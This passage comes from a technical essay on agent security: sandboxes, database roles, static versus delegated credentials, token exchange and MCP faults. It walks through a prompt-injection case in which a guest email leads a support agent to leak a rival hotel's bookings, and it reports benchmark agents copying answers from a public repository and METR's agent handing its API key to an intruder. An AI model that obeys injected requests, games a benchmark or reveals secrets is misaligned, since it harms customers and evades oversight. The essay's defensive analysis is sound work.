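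Five questions are too few to establish a difference in accuracy. The old agent also had `ExecuteSQL`, so the change removed helper tools from an agent that already had an all-purpose one. Vercel also says the method worked only because its data was well documented.

A shell isn't always the best general tool, either. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents on questions about software bug reports and code changes. An agent with SQL answered every question correctly for a total of $0.51, while an agent with Bash, a common shell, answered 52.7% correctly for $3.34. The gap narrowed after engineers fixed slow commands and corrected five faulty reference answers. An agent with both tools was the most reliable because it checked its SQL results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only SQL.

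*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, is the largest comparison. It tested two models on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The table gives average scores in percent, first for Claude Opus 4.8, then for GPT-5.5.

| What the agent had | Software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tools, called directly | 44.9 / 45.3 | 41.1 / 39.8 |
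| Scripts that could call only the listed tools | 52.9 / 45.1 | 40.1 / 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 / 67.1 | 48.5 / 44.6 |
| Shell and listed tools | 67.2 / 66.3 | 47.2 / 45.5 |

The shell clearly performed best, and it used 19 to 72% fewer tokens than direct calls. This is the best evidence against narrow tools, but the reason for the shell's lead is uncertain. Scripts limited to the listed tools gained much less, so the ability to write code can't explain most of the lead. Models may know shells better. The shell could also reach parts of the company's software that the 60 listed tools didn't cover, so some of the lead may come from access that a security engineer would want to remove.

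Most of the tools listed in the other benchmark weren't narrow. Seven of the 20 were combined tools like `manage_booking`, each covering a whole application such as email or spreadsheets, and seven more only described how to use them. The smaller difference there is therefore weak evidence about narrow tools.

Mak and colleagues recommend a shell when a company can isolate the code that the agent runs, and scripts that call a fixed list of tools when security rules require such a list. Cloudflare itself recommends direct calls for simple tasks with a small, known set of tools.

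### Workflow tools are a different thing

A company can also reduce the number of calls by writing a workflow tool, a single tool that carries out a fixed business task in several steps. People often confuse workflow tools with all-purpose tools because both replace many tools with one.

The bank Nubank uses workflow tools in customer support. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer whose card hasn't arrived. The agent needs the parcel's status from the delivery company and the order's status from the bank's system. Nubank's engineers put both lookups into one "composite tool", so the model can't call them in the wrong order or lose the first result. The tool returns only the fields the model needs.

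This tool can answer only one kind of question, however many steps it contains. It adds very little to what the agent's tools can express (*T*), and an engineer can test each of its paths before release. A shell adds nearly everything a computer can do, which is too much for anyone to test in full.

For the booking company, a workflow tool `move_booking(id, arrival)` could check for a free room, change the dates and email the guest. If the email fails, the model may call the tool again, and the second call mustn't repeat any change or charge. Gupta and colleagues require every tool that takes an action to be safe to repeat.

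Nubank's card-delivery agent raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 percentage points over earlier versions. That result reflects the whole redesign, including new instructions and testing methods, so it doesn't show how much the composite tools contributed. Workflow tools can also be too specialized. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that overly task-specific tools often made agents less adaptable, and that agents rarely or never used some complex tools.

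Workflow tools therefore suit frequent tasks whose steps an engineer knows in advance. With `compare_occupancy(month_a, month_b)`, an agent could answer the question about June in one call, without a script. The same tool wouldn't help it find out whether cancellations rise before public holidays. An agent needs a general tool to answer questions that nobody has anticipated.

### Limits beneath the tool

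With a general tool, *T* is so large that schemas and tool names offer little protection. The engineer has to restrict the machine that runs the code, its network access and the database account it uses.

Mak and colleagues had to do this in their own study. During development, agents with shell access extracted answers from the benchmark's public code repository instead of doing the work. Other agents read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them questions. The researchers blocked the repository's address and encrypted the files.

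A sandbox can give the code its own small file system, with an empty working folder and copies of the files the task needs, so the code can't open any others. Carey describes a stricter sandbox at Cloudflare, with no file system and outside connections off by default. A sandbox should also limit memory and running time, so an endless loop stops.

If the task needs the internet, a list of permitted addresses can block connections to all others, but it still allows any request to a permitted address, including one that carries stolen data. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox, can filter more precisely by checking the method, path and contents of every outgoing request before forwarding it. It can also add the credential, which keeps the key out of the sandbox. The proxy has to make the encrypted connection to the outside service itself, because otherwise it could see the address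 but not the contents.

Varda and Pai prefer to give the code no general network access. Cloudflare's sandbox contains a ready-made object for each permitted service, and calls on that object go to a supervising program outside the sandbox. They argue this sets a clearer boundary than filtering, because a filter often can't distinguish the traffic a service needs from other traffic.

At the database, the company can create a role, which is an account with its own permissions. Vercel gives its data agent read-only access in this way. Row-level rules go further by deciding which rows of a table each role can see. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the booking company could write:

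```
CREATE ROLE hotel_17_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON occupancy TO hotel_17_reader;

ALTER TABLE occupancy ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY only_hotel_17 ON occupancy
  FOR SELECT TO hotel_17_reader
  USING (hotel_id = 17);
```

The second line lets the role read one table and change nothing. The last four lines hide every row that doesn't belong to hotel 17, whatever query the role sends.

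A read-only role can still change data through a stored function. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, so `SELECT cancel_booking(4417)` would fail for this role. But a developer can mark a function to run with its owner's permissions, and by default every role may call it. The same call would then cancel the booking, making the function a confused deputy. The company has to revoke the default right to call such functions.

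### One script in the booking company

Suppose the company also lets hotel managers use the reporting agent. The manager of hotel 17 asks for a spreadsheet of occupancy in June, with public holidays marked. The model writes this script, in which `db` and `http` are objects that the harness provides:

```
import csv

rows = db.query("""
    SELECT night, rooms_sold, rooms_total
    FROM occupancy
    WHERE hotel_id = 17
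      AND night BETWEEN '2027-06-01' AND '2027-06-30'
""")
holidays = http.get("holidays.example/2027")

with open("/work/june.csv", "w") as f:
    out = csv.writer(f)
    for r in rows:
        share = r.rooms_sold / r.rooms_total
        out.writerow([r.night, share, r.night in holidays])

print(len(rows), "nights written")
```

The harness connects to the database as `hotel_17_reader`. The sandbox contains only the folder `/work`, and the network allows only `holidays.example`, through a proxy. A mistake by the model or an injected instruction could change the script in several ways:

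| Change to the script | Result | Layer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| It omits `hotel_id = 17` | The database still returns only hotel 17's rows | Row-level rule |
| It sends `DELETE FROM occupancy` | The database refuses | Read-only role |
| It opens a file of keys in another folder | The file doesn't exist in the sandbox | Limited file system |
| It sends the rows to `collect.example` | The connection fails | Permitted addresses |
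| It requests `holidays.example/2027?note=` followed by the rows | The proxy refuses, because it accepts only a year after the slash | Proxy |
| It loops forever | The sandbox stops it after a minute | Time limit |

The list of permitted addresses would not block the fifth change, because the list includes the holiday service. The first change is the most likely to happen by accident, and without the row-level rule the manager would receive figures from 199 other hotels.

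None of these layers would detect the error if the script counted closed rooms as empty and reported the wrong occupancy. Felendler and colleagues make a similar point about attacks, since several of theirs succeeded using only what the sandbox permitted. The limits also cover only the script, so if the reporting agent had a separate tool for sending email, the model could print the rows and then send them to someone else.

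A general tool is therefore easier to justify for reading than for writing. A database role can stop the reporting agent from changing anything, but a role that lets the billing agent issue refunds also lets it issue mistaken ones. The billing agent also gains little from a general tool because it needs only three operations.

### Limits that the script could change

Some similar limits don't hold because the model's own code can remove them. For example, PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting makes a connection refuse changes, but any program using the connection can turn it off with one line of SQL. The setting protects against accidents but not against a script that includes that line. Withholding write permission from the database role is safer because the role can't grant itself that permission.

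Row-level rules can have the same weakness. Many applications store the current customer's number in a variable on the database connection, and the rule compares each row with that variable. This works as long as the application's own code writes all the SQL. If the model can write any SQL, a script can set the variable to another hotel's number and read that hotel's rows. The policy for `hotel_17_reader` avoids this by depending on the account that logged in. Similarly, a list of permitted addresses gives no protection if the script can edit the file that contains it.

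A broad tool is acceptable only if the model's code can't change the tool's limits and the company could tolerate anything the code might do within them. Cloudflare's `execute()` lets the model choose any method and path, as the booking company's `call_api` does. It can still meet both conditions because its code runs in a sandbox and its access token carries only the permissions the user approved when connecting. `call_api` doesn't meet them because its shared key has no such limits.

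## One static API key shared by several agents

The key behind `call_api` is a static API key, and all three of the booking company's agents send it. An engineer once copied the string from a settings page in the booking system and stored it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Since then, each new agent has needed only the same line in its configuration:

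```
BOOKING_API_KEY=bk_live_9f27c1...
```

### Why teams do it

The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in to a service and approve limited access for another program. The program then receives a token, a credential that normally covers only what the user approved. Someone has to register the program with the service, build the login step, and store and renew the tokens. A login page also does little for an agent that prepares reports at night, when nobody is there to log in.

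Some teams have to use static keys. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that not every service supports OAuth, so many MCP tools ask the user for a long-lived API key instead. Other teams use static keys out of habit. Skverer (2025) reports in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that almost all of the first sample MCP servers relied on broad credentials that never expired. Developers kept copying that pattern after the official examples had changed.

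A static key is a reasonable choice for one developer whose agent looks up the weather. It becomes a problem when several agents share one to access a system that holds other people's records and money.

### What the booking system receives

When the billing agent issues a refund, the harness sends a request like this:

```
POST /invoices/88213/refund
Authorization: Bearer bk_live_9f27c1...

{"amount": 12000}
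```

The booking system looks up the string in its table of keys, finds the account it belongs to, checks that the key permits refunds, and pays 120 euros. Engineers call this a bearer key because anyone who has it can use it. The token that PocketOS's agent found in a file worked the same way.

The request doesn't contain the name of the agent, the person it is working for or the reason for the refund. With a shared bearer key, the booking system can establish only that the sender has a copy of the key, so it would respond the same way to the support agent and to a thief. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a service should also consider whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and who delegated that authority.

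### Who did it, and with how much access

Suppose a hotel complains about a refund it never agreed to. The booking system's log for that minute reads:

```
14:02:11  key=main  GET   /bookings/4417
14:02:12  key=main  POST  /invoices/88213/refund
14:02:15  key=main  GET   /revenue?hotel=all
```

The refund probably came from the billing agent, but any of the three could have sent it through `call_api`. The harness's log might show which one did, if it is complete, but it would not include requests from someone who stole the key. The company could have each agent add a header such as `X-Agent: billing` to its requests. That would help with ordinary debugging, but anyone with the key can put any value in the header.

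Agents that use a person's login create a similar problem. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate users in ways outside services can't detect, which leaves nobody clearly accountable. It recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out, neither of which the booking company's key identifies.

A shared key also has to permit everything that any of its users needs. To see how much this adds, count each combination of one operation and one hotel as one permission:

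| Key | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Covers one support request at one hotel | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Static key used only by the support agent | 4 × 200 = 800 |
| Static key for all three agents, limited to what they need | 9 × 200 = 1,800 |
| The company's actual key | 12 × 200 = 2,400 |

Even without sharing, a static key for the support agent needs 800 permissions, because it has to work for a guest at any hotel. Sharing adds another 1,000. Counting permissions understates the danger of sharing, because it treats them all as equal. The extra 1,000 include refunds at every hotel, and sharing makes them available to the agent that reads emails from strangers.

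### A key that nobody can safely switch off

Because a static key never expires, a thief who finds a copy two years later, in an old log file or on a former contractor's laptop, can still use it. A key that expires after an hour would be useless by then. Expiry helps less if the thief can return to the same place and copy the replacement.

Revoking a key is harder when agents share it. Suppose the company finds its key in a public code repository on a Saturday. Revoking the key locks out any thief, but it also stops all three agents, so guests get no replies and the company can't pay refunds. The agents stay offline until someone replaces the key everywhere it was copied, and after two years there may be no complete list of those places. The team may therefore leave the exposed key active until Monday.

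Many services allow two valid keys at once, so in a planned replacement the company can create a new key, move the agents to it one by one, and then revoke the old key. If the old key has been stolen, however, the thief's copy keeps working until the company revokes it. If each agent had its own key, the company could see from the log which key the thief was using, then stop that agent and leave the other two running.

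### One hotel reads another's bookings

The shared key also removes the separation between the company's customers. Hotel 17 and hotel 52 compete in the same town. Someone writes to the support agent at hotel 17's address with a question about late arrivals. Further down in the message, the sender asks the agent to look up hotel 52's bookings for 12 June and include the guests' names, "to confirm the group rate".

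Assume that the company has already replaced `call_api` with narrow tools. The attack can still succeed:

1. The harness gives the message to the model. The harness has a record that the message arrived at hotel 17's address.
2. The model treats the request about hotel 52 as part of the task and calls `find_booking(hotel=52, date="2027-06-12")`.
3. The harness checks the arguments. Hotel 52 exists and the date is valid, so the call passes.
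4. The harness adds the shared key and sends the request.
5. The booking system finds that the key is valid and permits lookups at all 200 hotels. It returns the bookings.
6. The model includes the names in its reply, which goes to the person who wrote to hotel 17.

These are the requests for a legitimate lookup and for the stolen one:

```
GET /bookings?hotel=17&date=2027-06-12
Authorization: Bearer bk_live_9f27c1...

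GET /bookings?hotel=52&date=2027-06-12
Authorization: Bearer bk_live_9f27c1...
```

The second request is improper only because of who asked for it, and the harness never sent that information. If hotel 52's own manager asked the same question ten minutes later, the agent would send exactly the same lines.

The support agent is a confused deputy here, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Surapani and colleagues trace the problem in agents to a division of roles in which one party requests the task, the model chooses the action, the harness holds the credential, and a separate service receives the request. The same leak can happen without an attacker if the model writes 71 instead of 17.

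The company could add a check to the tool's code that compares the hotel in each call with the address that received the message. This works, but with a shared key it is the only safeguard, and any new tool without the check would again allow calls for the wrong hotel. Asking the model which hotel the sender belongs to would not help, since the message can influence that answer too.

The 2025 Supabase demonstration had the same structure, because the coding assistant could read private tables that the writer of the support ticket couldn't. It involved a single assistant, so it shows that a credential broader than the requester's own rights is dangerous even when only one agent uses it.

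### How common static keys are

The widely repeated figures that 53% of MCP servers use static keys and 8.5% use OAuth both come from Skverer's report, which the security company Astrix published in October 2025. Skverer collected the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers, although Astrix advertises more than 5,200.

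The language model couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers. About 86% of the servers it could classify used static keys. Nobody checked the servers' code, and Astrix sells products for managing agents' credentials.

Two newer studies contacted live servers instead of reading documentation. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used security search engines to find servers on the public internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources and ran security tests on the servers.

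| Study | Date | Servers | Static key | OAuth | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | October 2025 | open-source, from documentation | 53% | 8.5% | 26.4% unidentified, the rest no credential |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live | 29.0% | 30.5% | 40.6% no login |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 live | no separate figure | 8.2% | 91.8% without OAuth |

The first two studies measured different things, so the table doesn't show that static keys fell from 53% to 29% in seven months. An agent logs in to an MCP server, which then logs in to the service behind it, such as a database. Zhou and colleagues examined the first login, while Skverer looked mainly at the credentials servers need for the second. One server can require OAuth from every agent and still use a single static key for the database.

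Padilla found a much smaller share of servers using OAuth than Zhou and colleagues did, perhaps because outsiders can more easily test servers without a login. The missing logins may also be less alarming than they look, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked at random were tests or demonstrations. One, however, exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

OAuth does not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one security flaw in each.

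None of these studies counted how many agents use each key. A key counts as "static" whether one agent uses it or twenty share it, so the figures don't measure how common sharing is.

### Keys that scripts print into the model's context

A careless script can pass a key to the model. Developers often print a value while testing to check that it has loaded, which does little harm on their own screens. But when an agent runs the script, the harness returns the printed text to the model. The key is then in the context window, where an attacker can request it through an injected instruction, and it may also end up in the trace.

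In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in published skills, which often contain scripts as well as instructions. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, searched the text and code for signs of credentials, and ran 3,156 candidates in a sandbox with fake keys. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

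They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Developers' negligence explained 437 of these, and the other 83 were malicious. Many skills leaked in more than one way, for a total of 1,708 separate problems. Printed output caused 1,007 of them, or 59%. The paper highlights a higher figure, 73.5%, which counts only the 1,371 problems due to negligence.

One skill for Google's office software printed the user's account token and the token used to renew it. Another 237 skills worked properly in ordinary use but leaked a key when they processed a web page or other content containing a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues counted a skill if the attack worked in at least one of three attempts, so the figure is the number of skills an attacker could exploit and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed. The study didn't look for actual thefts.

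Some developers had written keys directly into their published code. After they removed the keys, more than 50 independent copies of the code still contained them. Deleting a key from a file doesn't disable it, so a developer who has published one also needs to revoke it.

Sharing a key makes such a leak more damaging. With three agents, there are three places where a key can leak, whether they share one or each have their own. But if a script printed the reporting agent's own key, a thief would get 400 permissions, all read-only. With a shared key, even a carefully limited one, the same mistake would expose 1,800 permissions, including those for refunds.

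### The Drift tokens

The sales software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Drift connects to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from those records directly, without going through the chat agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

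*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its investigation, dates the intruder's activity from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token for Salesforce. By 28 August the investigators had found that the intruder also had tokens for Drift's email connection, and they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

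The main weakness was that Salesloft stored tokens for hundreds of companies in one place, so one break-in exposed them all. The tokens' long life probably made the breach worse. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's summary, reports that intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. If the intruders copied the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. The tokens' broad permissions also mattered, because they let the intruders export records in bulk.

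Each customer had its own OAuth tokens, so the problem was not a static API key shared among agents. OAuth often pairs a short-lived token with a refresh token that obtains new ones, and the intruder stole refresh tokens as well. A company that replaces API keys with OAuth but keeps all its refresh tokens in one place is still exposed to this kind of theft.

The intruder also searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, explained that customers sometimes include such secrets in support tickets. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all.

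The email tokens gave narrower access. They worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder reached very few mailboxes and couldn't open others at the same companies.

### The key at METR

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a theft that happened in March in a post dated 31 August. A researcher was running agents on a rented personal server behind a login page. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key.

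The agent played no further part in the theft after revealing the key. The intruder then set up permanent access to the server and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI company had given METR for free.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations routinely use large amounts of computing and produce strange errors, so heavy use didn't stand out. Its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the AI company had rejected for exceeding rate limits. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

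The key's long life and lack of a spending limit contributed most to the loss. Shorter-lived keys might not have been enough on their own, because the intruder could have returned to the server and copied each new one. A limit of a few thousand dollars a day would have reduced the loss even if nobody had noticed the theft. METR doesn't report whether anyone else was using the same key, but it belonged to a general-use account, and the organisation's normal activity helped to hide the thief's.

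The stolen key worked only for publicly available models, which kept the theft from becoming worse. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models and confidential data separately. Its investigation found no compromise beyond the one key.

### Railway's store of customer keys

Railway runs other companies' software on its servers. Many customers store their API keys, including keys for paid AI models, there as environment variables. On 20 October 2026 an intruder exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that prepare customers' software for release, and read a credential those machines used.

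Railway's engineers intended the credential only for build work, such as uploading finished software. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that an internal scheduling system accepted it anyway. The intruder used that system to read records of other builds, including some customers' secrets, and used the credential to copy Railway's source code.

Railway revoked the credential about ten hours after the intruder first exploited the flaw, but by then the intruder could search the source code for other ways in. According to TechRadar's news report on the breach (2026), the intruder found a faulty login mechanism and used it to obtain temporary cloud credentials. With these, the intruder reached the database of customers' encrypted variables and the information needed to decrypt them. The intruder may have decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces,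 or about 100,000. Thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges.

The first stage of the attack was possible because the build credential worked on a system that should have rejected it. The credential was supposed to have a narrow scope, but the systems that received it didn't enforce the limit. Because Railway stored its customers' keys centrally, the intruders could then steal from many customers through one break-in. The stolen keys were useful because they still worked outside Railway. Several build machines shared the same credential, but Railway could still trace the suspicious requests to the build where the intrusion began.

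The intruder used AI agents to look for weaknesses, and Railway describes the struggle as "a contest of agent speed". But the intruder stole the keys, not a customer's agent. Temporary credentials didn't prevent the theft because they lasted long enough for the intruder to reach the database.

Another hosting company, Zeabur, had a similar breach in August 2026. Lin reports that an intruder read part of the production database, including customers' API keys and database passwords.

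Railway's response also shows how hard it can be to revoke keys when one company stores them for all its customers. In *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) advised all users on 21 October to replace every key stored on Railway immediately. But Railway had paused all deployments, so users couldn't release new versions of their software. A customer who revoked a key at once could therefore have left a running application without a valid key until deployments resumed. Railway restored builds for all its customers late the next day.

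## Credentials issued to one agent for one task

The booking company can replace its shared key with tokens that each cover one task. A token for a refund might work for five minutes, at one hotel, for one invoice. The company needs an authorization server to issue these tokens. This program checks who is asking for access, decides what to allow and creates the token.

### One refund, step by step

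The manager of hotel 17 asks the billing agent to refund 120 euros on invoice 88213.

1. The billing agent proves its identity. The company has given the agent's harness a private key that no other agent has, and the harness uses it to get a token that identifies the agent. The booking system doesn't accept this token, so a thief couldn't issue refunds with it alone.
2. The manager logs in and allows the billing agent to handle refunds. The harness receives a second token, which identifies the manager.
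3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a third, which will cover only this refund.
4. The authorization server checks that the manager may refund hotel 17's invoices and has allowed this agent to act. It then writes the new token and signs it, so that the booking system can detect any later change.
5. The harness sends the refund request with the new token. The booking system checks every field before it pays.

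Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the exchange in steps 3 and 4 in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. In shortened form, the harness sends:

```
grant_type     token-exchange
subject_token  (the manager's token)
actor_token    (the billing agent's token)
audience       booking-api
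scope          refund
```

The standard leaves the meaning of `scope` to each service. The booking company adds three fields of its own for the hotel, the invoice and the largest permitted amount in cents. The authorization server returns a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "login.booking.example",
  "sub": "manager@hotel17.example",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "booking-api",
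  "scope": "refund",
  "hotel": 17,
  "invoice": 88213,
  "max_amount": 12000,
  "exp": 1811858820
}
```

| Field | What it contains | When the booking system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the server that issued the token | it doesn't trust that server, or the signature doesn't match |
| `sub` | the person whose authority the agent is using | the manager has left hotel 17 |
| `act` | the agent that is acting | this agent may not issue refunds |
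| `aud` | the service the token is for, or "audience" | the token is for another service |
| `scope` and the company's three fields | the permitted action | the request is for anything else |
| `exp` | the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | that time has passed |

This token grants one permission for a single invoice, whereas the shared key granted 2,400 permissions. If the hotel later complains, the booking system's log can list both the manager and the billing agent.

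The agent could still use the token to issue the same refund twice within its five minutes, so the booking system also has to record that it has accepted the token and refuse it the second time.

### Acting for the manager, or as the manager

If the harness sends only the manager's token in step 3, the new token has no `act` field. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the booking system can't distinguish the agent from the manager. If the harness also sends the agent's token, the authorization server can record a delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. The manager's token may also contain a `may_act` field that names the billing agent, and the authorization server can use it to reject other agents.

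The authorization server should also verify which program is requesting the exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals the manager's token could trade it for new ones.

Delegation can pass through several agents. If the support agent receives a complaint and hands the refund to the billing agent, the token's `act` field names the billing agent and contains a second `act` field naming the support agent. The standard requires the booking system to consider only the current agent, not earlier ones, when it decides whether to allow the refund. The inner field still helps investigators, but a company that wants to block refunds started by the support agent must do so when it issues the token.

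The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one. If the company cancels the manager's login at 14:03, a refund token issued at 14:02 may keep working until 14:07, unless the company has a way to announce cancellations. A short token lifetime limits this delay. In the standard's examples, one token lasts 60 seconds and another lasts an hour.

### When nobody is logged in

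The reporting agent runs at night, with no manager present. It can act on its own behalf, using a token that names it in `sub` and permits only its two read operations. An agent that must act for an absent user may need a refresh token. Jones and colleagues allow this but expect most token exchanges not to include one. The theft of Drift's refresh tokens shows why a company should issue few of them.

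Guests who email the support agent don't log in either. For those messages, each hotel can give the agent standing permission to handle that hotel's bookings. When a message arrives at hotel 17's address, the harness requests a token for hotel 17. If the sender persuades the model to look up hotel 52's bookings, the booking system refuses the request.

This works only if the harness takes the hotel number from its own record of where the message arrived. If it copied the number from the model's tool call, the authorization server would issue a valid token for hotel 52, and the agent would again be a confused deputy.

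### A broker that holds the secrets

In these examples, the model never reads the token, but that is harder to guarantee when an agent runs code that may be able to open the harness's files.

Brokered execution moves the secrets to a separate program. The model, or the code it wrote, only names a connection:

```
{"tool": "get_invoice", "connection": "hotel-17", "id": 88213}
```

The broker finds the secret for `hotel-17` in a vault (an encrypted store), adds it to the request and sends it to the booking system. The broker also has to check which connections the current task may use. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the model use `hotel-52` instead.

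Srinivasan (2026), in *Bridging Protocol and Production*, recommends a broker that verifies the user's token on every request, adds the user's identity itself, checks whether that user may call the tool, and removes other customers' records from the response. The recommendation comes from work on an agent that employees of an unnamed company used to raise their limits on cloud services. The company's system passed each user's email address as an ordinary tool argument. Nothing proved that the address belonged to the person asking, and every tool had to handle it correctly. Srinivasan doesn't measure how many leaks the broker prevents.

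#### A test with 16 probes

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran two sets of probes from inside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Each set had access to one connection, either to GitHub or to FRED, a source of economic data. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

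One probe tested whether the vault worked. The code requested GitHub's page for the logged-in user without supplying a key, and GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have added the key.

Other probes searched for a key that the code could read. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognizable secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. The researchers also tried two addresses from which programs on cloud machines can often get credentials, but neither responded within six seconds.

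The researchers then checked whether the vault would send a key to the wrong place. They called three echo services, websites that return the requests they receive, and found no key in the responses. A request to OpenAI's API failed because it carried no credential, even though the GitHub connection was active.

All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the FRED connection didn't work. The vault was configured to put the key in a request header, while FRED's key belongs in the web address. No key leaked, but the agent got no data. The researchers scored this as a functional fault, so the security result is still 16 out of 16.

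Sixteen probes of one company's product can't show how often vaults leak. The researchers searched for common key formats, so they could have missed an unusual one. They didn't test what happens if GitHub redirects a request to another site, where a poorly designed vault might also send the key. They also didn't test a hostile or compromised service at the permitted address, which could put the key in the model's context by copying it into a reply.

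Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without vault | With vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code sends a secret to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a secret in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
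| Logs or error messages contain a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connection incorrectly | 9 | 6 |
| A planted instruction misleads the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has too much access | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the researchers' judgments and don't come from the probes. Their order is still plausible, because a vault hides a key without reducing what the key permits, so excess access remains the largest risk. The score of 12 for planted instructions is the least certain because the probes didn't use a model. The researchers suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

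### Forwarding a token to another service

Zhou and colleagues' server tests showed that moving from static keys to OAuth still leaves room for mistakes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes two faults that can recreate the confused deputy problem.

The first is token passthrough. Suppose the booking company puts an MCP server between its agents and the booking system, and this server enforces the 500-euro limit on refunds. The agent's token should name the MCP server as its audience, and the server should use a different token for the booking system. But a developer in a hurry might have the server forward the agent's token unchanged, then turn off the booking system's audience check so the request succeeds.

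The billing agent's token now works at both the MCP server and the booking system, so anyone who holds it can skip the MCP server and ask the booking system directly for a refund of 12,000 euros. The booking system's log may also show a forwarded request as coming from the agent when the MCP server sent it, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If other services skip the audience check too, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the tokens stolen there at the others.

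To fix this, each service has to reject tokens issued for another service. The MCP server can then use token exchange to swap the token it received for one issued for the booking system. Jones and colleagues use almost the same case as their main example.

### One consent reused for another program

The second fault affects an MCP server that acts as a proxy, connecting many programs to someone else's service. Suppose hotel managers use such a proxy to connect their assistants to an online calendar. The calendar service knows the proxy by a single client ID, the name under which a program registers for OAuth, whichever assistant is asking. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

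1. A manager connects an assistant through the proxy. The calendar service asks for consent, the manager agrees, and the service stores a cookie in the manager's browser to remember that it has consent for the proxy.
2. The attacker registers a new program with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends the manager a link that starts a login for this new program.
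4. The manager clicks. The calendar service finds the cookie, recognizes the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen.
5. The calendar service sends a code to the proxy. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker trades that code for a token and reads the manager's calendar through the proxy.

The manager agreed to connect one program, but the calendar service applied that consent to every program behind the proxy. The attack needs the single client ID, open registration of new programs, the cookie, and a proxy that doesn't itself ask for consent.

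The proxy's developer can fix the last of these. Before sending a user to the calendar service, the proxy should show its own consent page listing the program's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. It should store the user's decisions separately for each program.

### Permissions requested in advance

A third fault is that a program may request every permission it might ever need when it first connects, to avoid interrupting users later. A stolen token is then almost as useful to a thief as the shared key, and revoking it stops all of the program's work at once. Users may also refuse a long list of permissions, or approve it without reading it.

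Requesting access to several services at once makes this worse. Jones and colleagues explain that a token with several scopes and several audiences effectively permits every scope at every service. If the reporting agent asked for "read" at the booking system and "send" at an email service in one request, it would also be asking to send from the booking system and read the email. Making two separate requests avoids this.

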